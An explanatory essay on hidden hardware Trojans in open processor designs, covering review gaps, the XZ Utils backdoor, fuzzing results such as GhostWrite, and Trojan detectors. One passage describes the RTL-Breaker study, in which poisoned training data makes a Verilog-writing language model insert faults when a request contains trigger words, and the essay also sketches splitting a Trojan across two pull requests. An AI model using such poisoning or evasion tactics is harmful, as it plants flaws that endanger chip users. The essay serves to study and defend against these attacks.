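Legitimate changes can be far larger than a Trojan. Engineers at the French company Thales designed a version of CVA6 that can start two instructions at once. The OpenHW Foundation reports that it was 40% faster and took up 11% more area. That increase in area is roughly 240 times what Moschos and Keromytis's Trojan added to the same core, although the two measures of size differ slightly. An attacker could hide a Trojan in a change of that size much more easily than in a pull request of its own.

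lowRISC asks Ibex contributors to split large contributions into smaller commits, the individual sets of edits that Git records, and to keep unrelated changes apart. This makes each commit easier to understand, but it also lets an attacker spread a Trojan over several commits that look harmless individually.

Qualified reviewers are scarce. OpenTitan tells contributors to ask no more than two to five people for a review, because the workload would otherwise become unsustainable, and anyone asked may decline. OpenTitan's *Committers* limits unconditional approval to reviewers with enough expertise in the part of the design being changed. For a change to a core's privilege checks, this means someone who knows the ISA, the core and how attackers exploit hardware, and a project may have only a handful of such people.

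The code relevant to a change is often in several places. CHIPS Alliance's *VeeR EL2 RISC-V Core* lists separate folders for the parts that fetch, decode and execute instructions, and another for the debugger. A privilege check can depend on code in all of them. A pull request highlights the changed lines, so a reviewer can approve them without looking at the unchanged code that makes them dangerous.

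Code that makes a processor faster is particularly hard to review. Fast cores start work on instructions before determining whether those instructions should run, and cancel the work if they should not. The RTL for this has many special cases, some of which only save a clock cycle, so another one would not stand out. Checking a contributor's claim that the new case prevents a delay could take days.

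Two edits can also be safe separately and unsafe together. Consider a made-up core with an internal register that only the debugger should use. Two safeguards keep ordinary programs away from it:

- The decoder rejects any register number that is not on the list of registers for software.
- A permission table, in a different file, refuses access to any register that it does not mention.

A contributor proposes removing the decoder's check for unlisted registers to make the core faster, and correctly explains that the permission table already refuses them. From another account, the same person proposes shortening the permission table by letting it allow unlisted registers, and correctly explains that the decoder already rejects them. If both pull requests are open at the same time, each reviewer compares the change with a main branch that still has the other safeguard. Git reports no conflict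 because the edits are in different files. Once a committer merges both, any program can use the debugger's register.

Every documented register still works, so tests of those registers pass. A test of the unlisted register numbers would expose the problem. Even then, the reviewers would not know whether they had found an attack, because two honest engineers could have made the same edits.

### Two precedents from software

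XZ Utils is a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. A user called Jia Tan made useful contributions to it for more than two years and became a maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins. Much of the backdoor was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public repository, so reading the repository was not enough to find it. The developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor the following month, after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

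The other precedent is an experiment on Linux reviewers. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to submit small fixes that would have introduced security flaws. Wu and Lu argued in a 2021 paper that such "hypocrite commits" were a practical way to attack open-source software. The Linux developers had not agreed to take part. One of the project's leaders banned the university from contributing, and Wu and Lu withdrew the paper.

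The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later reported that maintainers had caught or ignored every faulty patch in the experiment. This is encouraging, but the experiment included only a few patches, and a maintainer can ignore a patch without recognizing that it is dangerous. More worryingly, the board also reported that developers had rechecked 435 earlier changes from the university, nearly all made in good faith, and found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing. Reviewers who accept that many honest mistakes would probably also accept some deliberate ones that look the same.

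Jia Tan's method would work just as well on hardware projects, because they also give write access to people with a good record of contributions. When an Eclipse Foundation project for open RISC-V cores held an election for a new committer, the nomination cited the candidate's past contributions. This is a sensible way to choose, but a patient attacker can build up the same record. Hardware projects also have test files that few people read, and a released design can differ from the repository without anyone noticing unless someone rebuilds it and compares the two.

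A chipmaker usually spends months testing a fixed version of a design before manufacture, so engineers have more time to find a bad change than they would in software. But they may not get a clue like Freund's half-second delay, because a small Trojan can work without slowing the processor.

The biggest difference from software is that a chip is harder to fix once the tampering is discovered. Linux distributors could withdraw the affected versions of XZ Utils and send out safe ones, but nobody can remove gates from a chip already in a customer's computer. The owner of an FPGA can load a corrected design, and a microcode or firmware update can sometimes block the dangerous function on other chips. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to replace the chip or customers have to live with the flaw. The attacker also cannot change the secret trigger if someone publishes it.

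### What a signature shows

Contributor agreements are mainly about copyright, and the terms for CVA6 and OpenTitan don't include a promise that the code is safe. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Contributor Agreement (ECA) FAQ* (2022), contributors who sign the agreement that covers CVA6 promise that they wrote the code, have the right to contribute it and accept the project's licence. OpenTitan contributors accept similar terms by adding a "Signed-off-by" line to each commit.

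Projects differ in how they check contributors' identities. OpenHW Group compares the email address on each commit with the Eclipse Foundation's database of people who have signed a contributor agreement. Git lets users enter any name and address, so a match does not prove who wrote the code. CHIPS Alliance accepts contributions from non-members once they have signed, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. OpenTitan's *CLA* is stricter. It requires people contributing without an employer to be nominated by a member organisation, and companies outside the project to name the employees who may contribute. These rules make throwaway accounts harder to use, but they do not stop someone whom a member organisation already trusts.

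A cryptographic signature is much stronger evidence than a line of text. The contributor signs a commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that version. The signature can't show whether someone stole the key, whether the name on the account is real or whether the code is safe. Jia Tan's signatures on the XZ Utils releases that contained the backdoor were valid.

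Signatures and commit records are more useful once someone has found a problem. Git can list every change attributed to one person or to one company's email addresses, so investigators would at least know which other changes to recheck. This would help in a project the size of OpenTitan, which has had more than 200 contributors from over 25 organisations and more than 20 independent contributors.

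### When AI writes the RTL

A contributor may submit code written by AI. OpenTitan's *GenAI tools* policy accepts AI-generated contributions if a human submits them, has reviewed and understood them, and takes full responsibility for them. OpenTitan encourages contributors to disclose large blocks of generated code but does not require it, so the project's records don't show how much of its RTL is AI-generated. OpenHW Group (2026) has also amended CVA6's contribution guide and pull-request templates to cover AI.

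LibreLane, a set of open tools that turn RTL into a layout, has stricter rules. Its *Large Language Model Contribution Policy* rejects "agentic" submissions and requires a label on code that a human wrote with AI assistance. LibreLane depends mostly on volunteers, and unchecked AI-generated contributions were taking up too much of their time. AI can therefore worsen the shortage of reviewers, although AI tools that search RTL for Trojans may partly offset this.

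A model can also insert malicious code that its user never asked for. Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RTL-Breaker* by poisoning the training data of a model that writes Verilog, a common language for RTL. They assumed that the attacker controls some of the data, for example by owning GitHub repositories, but not the training itself. They further trained Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, on public Verilog code in which 4–5% of the examples were malicious. For a memory module, this meant four or five poisoned examples alongside 95 clean ones.

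The poisoned examples taught the model to add a fault whenever a certain word or code pattern appeared in the request. Mankali and colleagues looked for words rare in Verilog training data and found "secure" and "robust" among them. When a user asked for a "secure" memory module, the model wrote one that returned a fixed wrong value at one address. When asked for a "robust" arbiter, a circuit that shares access among several requesters, it wrote one that always favoured the same requester when a particular combination of requests arrived. A particular signal name made the model write a data queue that silently lost one value. In another case, the model wrote an adder that gave correct results but was slower than the clean model's, so testing its answers could not catch the change.

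The poisoned models looked almost normal on VerilogEval, a standard test of AI-written Verilog. In the two cases with reported figures, their scores were 0.97 and 0.95 times the clean model's. Mankali and colleagues conclude that VerilogEval could not detect the malicious code. A simpler explanation for the scores is that the test's requests rarely contain the trigger words, so the models rarely produced malicious code. Either way, a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Removing all comments from the training data would block triggers hidden in the comments, but it also cut the model's score by a factor of 1.62.

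These faults would be easy to find in the finished circuits. The memory module fails at one of 256 addresses, and the arbiter at one of 16 combinations, so a tester could quickly try every one. Mankali and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary testing might catch such faults and that a serious attacker would use a rarer condition. They worked with small blocks and an 8-billion-parameter model, and report no success rate for the attack. The experiment shows that poisoned data can plant a fault, but not that a model could write a Trojan that would pass the tests of a project like OpenTitan. Other researchers have begun work on defences, including *RTLGuard* (2026), which targets poisoned models of this kind.

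A poisoned model would make it harder to find out who was responsible. The person who submitted the Trojan could be an honest engineer with a real name, a valid signature and years of good work, who might have read the code and missed it. Rechecking that engineer's other contributions would not lead investigators to the attacker. They would need to know which model wrote the code, and OpenTitan does not require contributors to disclose that they used one.

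## Can testing reveal an undocumented instruction?

Testing can reveal an undocumented instruction that has an effect every time a program executes it. On one commercial RISC-V chip, researchers found almost 42 million undocumented encodings, the first in under a second. But testing is close to useless against a function that activates only when given a long secret value, and several published Trojans work this way.

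### Knowing what the processor should do

In a directed test, an engineer writes a short program with a known result, runs it on the core and compares the output. Directed tests are good for confirming that documented instructions work, but engineers write them from the manual, so they seldom test anything the manual omits. Randomly generated tests can have the same gap. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) reports that RISCV-DV, a widely used generator of RISC-V test programs, produces only valid instructions from the official standard.

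CHIPS Alliance also compares VeeR with a reference model, a program that computes what the registers and memory should contain after each instruction. Because the model supplies the right answers, it is practical to test with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. *Effective Processor Verification with Logic Fuzzer Enhanced Co-simulation* (Kabylkas, Thorn and colleagues, 2021) reports nine bugs found this way in the open cores CVA6, BlackParrot and BOOM, and four more found by also pushing the cores outside their normal flow of execution.

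If the model raises an exception for every undocumented encoding, the comparison exposes any core that does something else. It would catch both faulty decoders in the toy example as soon as the tester tried 110 and 111. But the model has to match the manual of the core under test, so someone has to add the vendor's custom instructions and decide what the model should do with encodings that RISC-V leaves unspecified.

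Random programs also tend to fail before most of their instructions run. *Cascade* (Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi, 2024) reports that, in 500 tests from an earlier fuzzer, DifuzzRTL, the median test executed only 1.7% of its random instructions. The paper's own fuzzer, also called Cascade, first runs a draft of each program on a reference model to find out what the registers will contain. It then rewrites the program so that its jumps depend on those values. If the core computes one of them incorrectly, the program jumps to the wrong place and never finishes, so Cascade can detect bugs just by checking for programs that hang. It found 37 new bugs in five of the six RISC-V cores it tested.

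New methods keep finding bugs in heavily tested cores. *SymbFuzz* (2025) reports 14 that earlier fuzzers missed, in a set of designs that included Ibex and CVA6.

### Christopher Domas's searches

The best-known search for hidden instructions was on x86, the ISA of Intel and AMD processors. An x86 instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, which allows about 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> combinations. Domas (2017), in *Breaking the x86 ISA*, cut this to about 100 million with a tool, sandsifter. It runs a candidate instruction, measures how many bytes the processor reads as part of it, and then tries every value of the last byte. If none of them changes the length or the exception, the tool moves back to the byte before. This skips most of the combinations that differ only in a constant or an address.

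Sandsifter runs as an ordinary program but can detect instructions it has no permission to use, because an x86 processor raises one exception for an encoding that doesn't exist and a different one for an instruction that needs more privilege. Domas compared the results with the output of a disassembler, which translates encodings into instruction names, and found undocumented instructions on all the major processors he tried. Many looked harmless. Some seemed to be second encodings of documented instructions, and Intel later added others to its manuals.

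In 2018 Domas found a more serious undocumented instruction in the VIA C3, an x86 processor used in cash machines and industrial equipment. The instruction, described in *GOD MODE unlocked* (Domas, 2018), starts a second core inside the chip that can bypass the privilege checks. It works only after software sets one bit in a configuration register. A full scan took about a day, too long to repeat for each of the 2,752 candidate bits. Domas spent a week finding out which bits he could set without crashing the machine, then set all of those at once and scanned again, which revealed exactly one new instruction. He had worked out the mechanism from published patents, so this was hardly a case of a contributor secretly adding an instruction. But a scan with that bit off would have missed it, as it would miss any instruction that depends on a setting the tester didn't try.

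### Eight processors compared

Differential fuzzing replaces the reference model with other processors. The tester runs the same instructions on several chips and investigates any difference in the results. *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024) quotes Michael Schwarz, one of RISCover's developers, who compares this to entering "0000" on five hotel safes. If only one safe opens, something is probably wrong with it.

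RISCover is a differential fuzzer for RISC-V chips that run Linux. A server sends each chip a short sequence of instructions, typically three, along with starting values for the registers. The chip runs them in user mode and reports any changes to registers and memory and any exceptions, and the server records results that differ from the majority. Thomas and colleagues favoured rare instructions, based on a count of 1.36 billion instructions in Debian Linux packages. They also tried encodings that appear in no official list. The method needs no source code and no special access to the chip.

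RISCover tested eight commercial processors: T-Head's C906, C908, C910 and C920, SiFive's U54, U74 and P550, and SpacemiT's X60. It found four new vulnerabilities. The C908 was the fastest, at 59,205 instructions a second, and the C906 ran 18,194.

| Processor | What an ordinary program can do | Time to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C910 and C920 | Write to any physical memory address (GhostWrite) | Under 1 second |
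| C906 | Halt the processor | Under 2 minutes |
| C908 | Halt the processor | Under 15 minutes |
| X60 | Halt the processor | Under 50 minutes |

The halts on the C908 and X60 come from illegal encodings close to those of real vector instructions, which process several values at once. The C906 halts only after a combination of instructions that use the same register, so trying each encoding once would not have revealed the problem.

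RISCover also found 41,943,072 undocumented encodings on the SiFive P550. They perform basic operations, such as shifts and loading a constant, that already have documented encodings. Thomas and colleagues suspect decoder bugs, and the numbers fit this. The encodings fall under two of the four major opcodes that RISC-V reserves for custom instructions and fill almost exactly five-eighths of each. A decoder that ignores most of the bits would produce large, regular blocks like these, much as the small core without a multiplier got 63 extra encodings of ADD. Since the encodings are in custom space, they don't violate the base ISA.

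The number of extra encodings also makes tampering hard to find. The P550 has 42 million of them, about 3.9% of all 32-bit instruction words, which is too many to examine by hand. A reviewer would have to group them by behaviour and check a few from each group, and could easily overlook one encoding with an additional, rarely active function.

A mismatch can also come from software. On a board with the U54, storing a zero at certain addresses sometimes wrote −1 instead. The board's firmware, which emulates these stores in machine mode, caused the error, and an update fixed it.

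Differential fuzzing can't detect a fault that all the tested processors share. If several companies built chips from the same tampered open core, comparing those chips with each other wouldn't reveal the tampering. RISCover also skips most instructions that access control registers, as well as any instruction whose result varies between identical cores, since these would cause too many false alarms. It doesn't test supervisor or machine mode. This is sensible for finding flaws that an ordinary user can exploit, but it leaves much of the processor's privileged behaviour untested.

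### GhostWrite

When a program stores data, the processor normally translates the program's virtual address into a physical one and checks whether the program may write there. On the C910 and C920, eight faulty vector-store instructions skip both steps. They treat the address as a physical one and write a byte directly to memory, bypassing the caches. Any program can therefore change any byte of memory, including the operating system's code, and can interfere with attached devices.

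RISCover found GhostWrite quickly because the bug needs no special operand, so the fuzzer only had to pick one of the eight faulty instructions out of 1,283. The C906 then raised a memory fault, but the C910 did not. Thomas and colleagues still had to work out what the instruction did by hand, varying its inputs and watching the operating system crash.

The flaw is as powerful as the Trojans built for research. On three C910 boards, every attempt to gain full control succeeded in less than a second. Thomas and colleagues could also read any memory by altering the tables that control address translation. This worked in all 20 attempts and took between 32 and 94 seconds. T-Head learned of the flaw in February 2024, according to Michely. No microcode update can repair it, so owners have to turn off the vector unit, which can make copying memory up to 33% slower on the C910. Linux has turned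 off the vector unit on affected chips since version 6.14.

Nobody has shown that GhostWrite was intentional, so it should be treated as a bug. It would also make a poor backdoor, because it has no secret trigger. Anyone who finds it can use it, and a fuzzer finds it almost immediately. An attacker who could alter the C910's design could have added a trigger with very little extra circuitry.

### Why the published source didn't contain the bug

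T-Head publishes source code for the C906 and C910 as openC906 and openC910. Thomas and colleagues ran Cascade on both for 14 days, using 64 processor cores. It found three identifiable mismatches, all in control registers and none with security implications, but it did not find GhostWrite.

Cascade failed partly because it doesn't generate vector instructions or illegal encodings. It also doesn't set up virtual memory, so a skipped address translation would have made no difference. But even a perfect fuzzer would have failed, because the faulty instructions are part of the vector unit, which the chips on sale have and openC910 lacks. T-Head left it out because the vector extension was not yet final, according to a comment in the project's repository.

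The C906's published source does contain the halting bug, and Thomas and colleagues reproduced it in simulation in two and a half minutes. Cascade missed this bug only because it doesn't generate the vendor's own instructions, which is easy to fix. But no improvement to a fuzzer could find GhostWrite in openC910, because the published source doesn't contain it. Reviewers of the source would have missed it for the same reason. To rely on their work, a buyer would also need evidence that the chip matches the source, for example from physical inspection.

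### How long a complete search takes

Trying every encoding once is practical. The lowest two bits of a 32-bit RISC-V instruction are always 11, and the other 30 bits allow 2<sup>30</sup> (about 1.07 billion) encodings. At 59,205 a second, testing them all takes about five hours. RISC-V also has 16-bit compressed instructions, but these have fewer than 50,000 possible encodings and add less than a second.

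Simulation is much slower: OpenC910 ran 26 instructions a second on one processor core, so the same search would take about 478 days. A tester could finish in about a week by dividing the work among 64 cores.

Testing every pair of instructions is already impractical because there are 2<sup>60</sup> pairs. Even if a tester arranged the instructions in one long sequence, so that each instruction ended one pair and began the next, a real chip would need about 617,000 years to run it.

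Next, suppose the hidden function runs only when given a secret 64-bit operand. The tester then has to try up to 2<sup>64</sup> values, even if they know which instruction to test.

| What the tester tries | Number of cases | Real chip, 59,205 a second | Simulated openC910, 26 a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every 32-bit encoding once | 2<sup>30</sup> | 5 hours | 478 days |
| Every pair of encodings | 2<sup>60</sup> | 617,000 years | 1.4 billion years |
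| One instruction with every 64-bit operand | 2<sup>64</sup> | 9.9 million years | 22 billion years |
| Every encoding with every 64-bit operand | 2<sup>94</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> years | 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> years |

Random testing doesn't help much. If each test activates the Trojan with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests activate it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

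For a small $p$, the chance of success reaches 50% at about $n = 0.69/p$. A tester guessing 64-bit operands at random would therefore need almost seven million years to have a 50% chance.

These figures somewhat understate what testing can do, because RISCover spends less than a quarter of its time running the test sequences. A program that tries operands in a tight loop might reach the billion a second assumed earlier for ADD, and a thousand chips could then finish the 64-bit search in about seven months. So a well-funded tester who suspects one particular instruction could just about find a 64-bit secret. But the same chips would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to find a 128-bit secret like the one in Moschos and Keromytis's Trojan.

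### How many bugs fuzzers miss

Counting the bugs that a fuzzer finds doesn't show how many it missed. For *Encarsia*, Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) therefore inserted their own bugs. They first studied 177 real bugs in open RISC-V cores and found that all of them fitted two patterns. Either the designer had used the wrong signal or expression, or a condition was wrong in some cases. The careless decoder in the toy example has the second fault because it doesn't check one bit. A real bug of the first kind in Ibex gave software unauthorized access to debug registers because the designer had used a partial result of an access check instead of the final result.

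The Encarsia program makes similar changes automatically, either by swapping two signals or by removing or loosening part of a condition. In one experiment it inserted about 1,000 bugs of each type per core, according to Bölcskei and colleagues. For each bug in their benchmark, they used formal methods to prove that some program could expose it. This makes the benchmark a fair test, since a fuzzer can't miss a bug simply because the bug has no visible effect.

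In the *Encarsia* tests, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz each found 41.67% of the bugs and Cascade found 40%, consistent with 25 and 24 bugs out of 60. The first two fuzzers found the same bugs with or without coverage feedback, which steers a fuzzer towards parts of the design it has not yet exercised. The choice of starting programs mattered more. The fuzzers missed some bugs for simple reasons, such as never trying certain instruction-set extensions or using filters for known bugs that also hid new ones. They missed others that depended on rare internal conditions, such as a full buffer discarding a value.

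The exact scores depend on the set-up. When Bölcskei and colleagues packaged the experiment for others to repeat, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz found three more bugs, apparently because the supporting software versions differed. These bugs would raise their scores to about 47%.

Fuzzers have improved since then. In *HiFuzz*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) train one program to plan the structure of each test and another to choose the mix of instructions, and reward both for reaching new behaviour. They report better coverage and bug detection than earlier fuzzers on Rocket, BOOM and CVA6. But Encarsia's bugs imitate accidental mistakes and weren't designed to evade tests, so a fuzzer that found all of them could still miss a Trojan with a 128-bit trigger.

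### Aiming at rare events

An attacker wants a trigger that ordinary programs almost never activate, so a tester can try to cause rare events. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this for processors whose source code the tester can't see.

The researchers started from mor1kx, an open core that *ATTRITION* also targeted with Trojans. They ran standard benchmarks on it in simulation and measured how often each single-bit internal signal was in its less common state and how often each multi-bit signal changed. For each signal that rarely did so, a script traced the circuit back towards the decoder to find which instructions affect it. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, turned the trace into a description of an event, such as a misaligned memory access, and wrote a program to cause it. If the program failed to compile, ran for too long or did not cause the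 event, the model received the error and tried again.

Hasan and colleagues then ran the programs on two other open cores, Marocchino and PicoRV32, which they treated as black boxes. Marocchino has the same ISA as mor1kx but executes instructions out of order. PicoRV32 is a small RISC-V core, for which the model translated the assembly code. They counted a signal as rare if its measure was at most 5%.

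| Core and part | Rare events | Events the programs caused | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marocchino, instruction fetch | 78 | 62 | 79% |
| Marocchino, decoder | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Marocchino, arithmetic unit | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Marocchino, memory access | 107 | 85 | 79% |
| Marocchino, control | 86 | 74 | 86% |
| PicoRV32, whole core | 101 | 86 | 85% |

For triggers that need several of these events in sequence, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60% in instruction fetch to almost 100% in the decoder and arithmetic unit.

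Tests written for one core work impressively well on others, but the results are weaker evidence about Trojans because Hasan and colleagues measured whether events occurred and did not insert Trojans and catch them. They could measure these events because they were simulating open cores and could watch the internal signals. On a real black-box chip, the tester would see only the outputs, and would detect a Trojan only if the test activated it and its payload produced an effect that the tester checks for.

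The threshold for calling a signal rare is also generous. A signal that takes its rare value in 5% of clock cycles does so millions of times a second on a modern processor. An attacker can combine many signals to make a trigger as rare as they like. One of the ATTRITION Trojans monitors four rare signals, and tests that produce each rare value separately don't produce the combination. The attacker could also run the published tests and build the trigger from events the tests didn't reach. On Marocchino, the tests missed 51 of 304 events.

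Testers with access to the design can target their tests more precisely. Saravanan and Manoj P D (2025), in *Logic Solver Guided Directed Fuzzing for Hardware Designs*, convert a netlist into logical equations and solve them for inputs that put chosen signals into chosen states. On PicoRV32, the solver reached all the requested states with 43 input patterns in 1.68 seconds, although the tests exercised only 74% of the targeted sites. They suggest targeting recently changed parts of a design, which would suit reviewing a pull request. A solver has a big advantage over guessing because the secret value is somewhere in the netlist. But someone still has to choose the suspicious signal, and the method doesn't work on parts missing from the published design, such as the C910's vector unit.

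### What testing can rule out

Testing can show that a documented custom instruction behaves as described for the inputs the tester tried. If the instruction has two 8-bit inputs, the tester can try all 65,536 combinations, which is a complete test if nothing else affects the result. With two 64-bit inputs, testing can still find ordinary mistakes, but it can't rule out that the instruction behaves differently for one particular pair of values.

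Testing is best at finding accidental undocumented instructions. A decoder that ignores a bit does so every time, so a five-hour scan will find the extra encodings. To rule them out, the tester has to repeat the scan at each privilege level and with each relevant setting, as the VIA C3 shows. Accidents triggered only by a particular sequence of instructions are harder to find, although RISCover found the one on the C906 in under two minutes.

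The same scan will find a deliberately hidden instruction that always works. An attacker who expects the scan can avoid it by making the encoding raise the normal exception until some other condition is met, as in the miniMIPS Trojan. A clean scan therefore can't rule out a hidden instruction that only the attacker knows how to unlock.

Testing can't rule out a documented instruction that misbehaves only for secret data or after a secret sequence. It might find a short or badly chosen trigger, so months of testing without a mismatch are some evidence against such a trigger, but almost no evidence against a 128-bit one. Ruling out a 128-bit trigger requires a method that covers all inputs at once, such as a mathematical proof.

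## Can tampering be found by analysing the design files?

Analysing the design files can sometimes reveal tampering. Even a trigger that no test will ever activate needs gates, and a program can examine those gates in the design files. Several methods find the kinds of Trojan they were designed to find, including ones with long secret triggers. But none has a track record on whole processors that would let a reviewer treat a clean result as proof, and false alarms accumulate quickly when nearly every change is legitimate.

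### Logic that the tests never used

Unused circuit identification (UCI) treats logic that did nothing during testing as suspicious, because a Trojan has to stay inactive in the tests to remain hidden. Matthew Hicks and colleagues wrote a program that traces which signals in the source code feed into others. For every pair in which a signal *t* depends on a signal *s*, the program records whether the two ever differ during the ordinary tests. If they never do, a plain wire from *s* to *t* would have passed the same tests, so UCI flags the logic between them.

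In a made-up example, a circuit decides whether a program may use a protected register. The designer intended the core's decision, *t*, to equal *s*, which is 1 when the program's privilege level allows access. A Trojan adds a signal *k*, which is 1 when a secret value is present, and grants access if either *s* or *k* is 1.

| Privilege level allows access (*s*) | Secret value present (*k*) | Core grants access (*t*) | Do the tests reach this row? |
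| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The tests never contain the secret value, so they reach only the top two rows, where *s* and *t* agree. UCI therefore flags the gate that combines *s* with *k*. A test that reached the third row would clear the flag, but it would also give access to a program without the necessary privilege. A tester who checks for this would see the fault directly, so the tampering seems detectable in both cases.

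UCI would flag the same gate if *k* came from a legitimate debug switch that nobody turned on during testing. A flag therefore means that the circuitry is untested, and somebody has to find out why. Hicks and colleagues avoided some of this work with a companion system, BlueChip. It removes the flagged circuitry and simulates in software any instruction that would have used it, so a false alarm mostly just slows the processor.

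### Circuits that escape the definition

In 2011, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, in *Defeating UCI*, showed that the attacker isn't trapped after all. (Hicks worked on both the method and the attack on it.) They wrote a program that builds small circuits, mostly with three gates or fewer, from one or two ordinary inputs and two trigger inputs. It kept a circuit only if it met three conditions:

- The trigger inputs have no effect on the output unless both are 1.
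- When both are 1, the output can change.
- No signal in the circuit stays equal to another that depends on it throughout ordinary use.

The program found 2,317 such circuits, which compute 75 of the 256 functions that could meet the first two conditions. The search assumed that the tests cover every ordinary input, so more thorough tests would not have helped UCI.

UCI can miss a harmful circuit because it looks only for logic that a wire could replace. Each part of the circuit can alter signals in some ordinary test, so that no signal merely copies another, while the parts together still give the normal output until the trigger arrives. UCI compares signals two at a time, so it doesn't detect this. The method can be extended to look also for logic that a single gate could replace, but Sturton and colleagues found a circuit that evades this version too.

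Extra tests also make UCI weaker. A new test can clear a flag by showing that two signals differ, but it can never add one. With a long trigger, extra tests remove flags without noticeably raising the chance of setting off the Trojan.

To show that this matters in practice, Sturton and colleagues used one of their circuits to build a backdoor into Leon3, the open core that King and colleagues had used for their Trojans. UCI did not flag it. The team then ran Linux on the tampered core, using an FPGA, and an ordinary program reached supervisor mode by executing a special sequence of instructions.

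"Defeating UCI: Building Stealthy and Malicious Hardware" seems right to conclude that a method relying only on tests has to name the class of malicious circuits it can catch and explain why that class is large enough, because a set of tests is an incomplete description of what a processor should do. The class that unused circuit identification (UCI) could catch was too small.

### Inputs that hardly matter

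FANCI, a tool from Columbia University, does without tests. It measures how much influence each input of a piece of logic has on the output, which it calls the control value:

$$\text{control value of } x \text{ on } y = \frac{\text{rows of the truth table in which flipping } x \text{ changes } y}{\text{all rows}}$$

In the four-row table, flipping *k* changes *t* in the two rows where *s* is 0, so *k* has a control value of 2/4, or 0.5, which is normal. But if the logic that produces *k* compares the registers with a 128-bit secret, each bit affects the result only when the other 127 match, so its control value is 2<sup>−127</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>−39</sup>.

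FANCI can't fill in a table with 2<sup>128</sup> rows, so it samples some of them. In any sample of practical size, flipping an input bit would never change the comparator's output, and FANCI flags the comparator for that reason. A longer secret makes the trigger harder to find with a fuzzer, which has to hit the one value that works, but easier to detect with FANCI, which looks for inputs that have no effect.

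FANCI's developers tested it against outside teams at the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, a contest that Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues describe in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*. Teams from several continents hid backdoors in designs they chose. Some designs came without source code or a specification. The defenders had about three days and spent about an hour per design examining FANCI's results by hand. They found every stealthy backdoor, including one triggered by a 66-bit code.

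They missed most of the backdoors that were active often, such as one that the reset signal switched on. FANCI is designed not to flag these, because their triggers have a strong influence on the circuit. Ordinary tests should catch them, so Waksman and colleagues recommend using FANCI and ordinary tests together. The contest provides little evidence about false alarms, because every submitted design contained a backdoor. The rules also limited designs to 10,000 gates, with some exceptions, and FANCI could not finish some of the larger modules in the time available.

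VeriTrust, another tool, again uses tests, but looks for inputs that were never needed to work out the output during those tests. In both tested rows of the table, *s* alone is enough to work out *t*, so VeriTrust flags *k*. The papers introducing FANCI and VeriTrust each reported that the tool flagged every Trojan tried from Trust-Hub, the main public collection of Trojan benchmarks. Researchers later built Trojans that evaded both tools.

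### Detectors that learn from examples

UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust each use a fixed definition of suspicious logic, which an attacker can read and design around. Machine-learning detectors learn from examples instead. Many are graph neural networks, which treat a circuit as a graph with gates or signals as nodes. The network gives each node a few numbers that describe it, then repeatedly combines them with those of its neighbours. After three rounds, a node's numbers reflect the circuit up to three steps away. A classifier then learns from labelled circuits which numbers are typical of Trojans.

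The benchmark designs for this work are small. Trust-Hub's largest have tens of thousands of gates, and many have only a few thousand. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a much larger collection for *TrojanLoC*, though its designs are also small. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to add Trojans to about 4,000 clean designs, each a single module, producing more than 17,000 tampered versions. TrojanLoC runs the source code through a language model already trained on a large amount of RTL, then classifies the numbers the model produces.

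On 4,407 test modules, TrojanLoC scored 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines the share of Trojans found with the share of alarms that are correct. An older graph network, GNN4TJ, scored 0.31. Another, TrojanSAINT, correctly classified about 80% of the modules it could process, but a detector that flagged every module would do equally well, because about 80% of the collection contains Trojans.

That mix also inflates TrojanLoC's F1 score. Its results imply that it flagged roughly 4% of the clean modules, but there were fewer than 900 of these, so the false alarms barely lower the score. The clean code comes from public projects and teaching materials, while one language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the Trojans. Xiao and colleagues removed comments and variable names that gave the Trojans away, but the detector could still be partly recognizing GPT-4.1's coding style, which a human attacker would not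 share.

General-purpose language models can also detect Trojans without special training. In Xiao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o found 94% of the Trojans by reading each module and judging whether it contained one. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on a memory, an encryption circuit and a serial port. Gemini 1.5 Pro detected the Trojans perfectly even after the researchers altered the code, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did worse. Some scores were 85.7%, which matches six out of seven, so the test was probably very small.

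PEARL, from the University of Missouri, gives a language model up to a few worked examples in the prompt before asking it about a new design. TechRadar covered it under the title *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*. How much work the tool creates for a reviewer depends on how often it flags clean code, which a success rate doesn't measure. The models it used are some generations old, and current ones would probably do better.

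VeriChat, a chatbot that can run design tools, works more like an engineer. Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026, *VeriChat*) tested it on an encryption component with a Trojan that leaks the key after a secret sequence of three bytes. VeriChat identified seven storage elements that the component didn't need, wrote a test that sent the right sequence, and confirmed the leak with formal tools. Each random attempt would have had about a 1 in 17 million chance of hitting the sequence, but VeriChat could read it in the source code.

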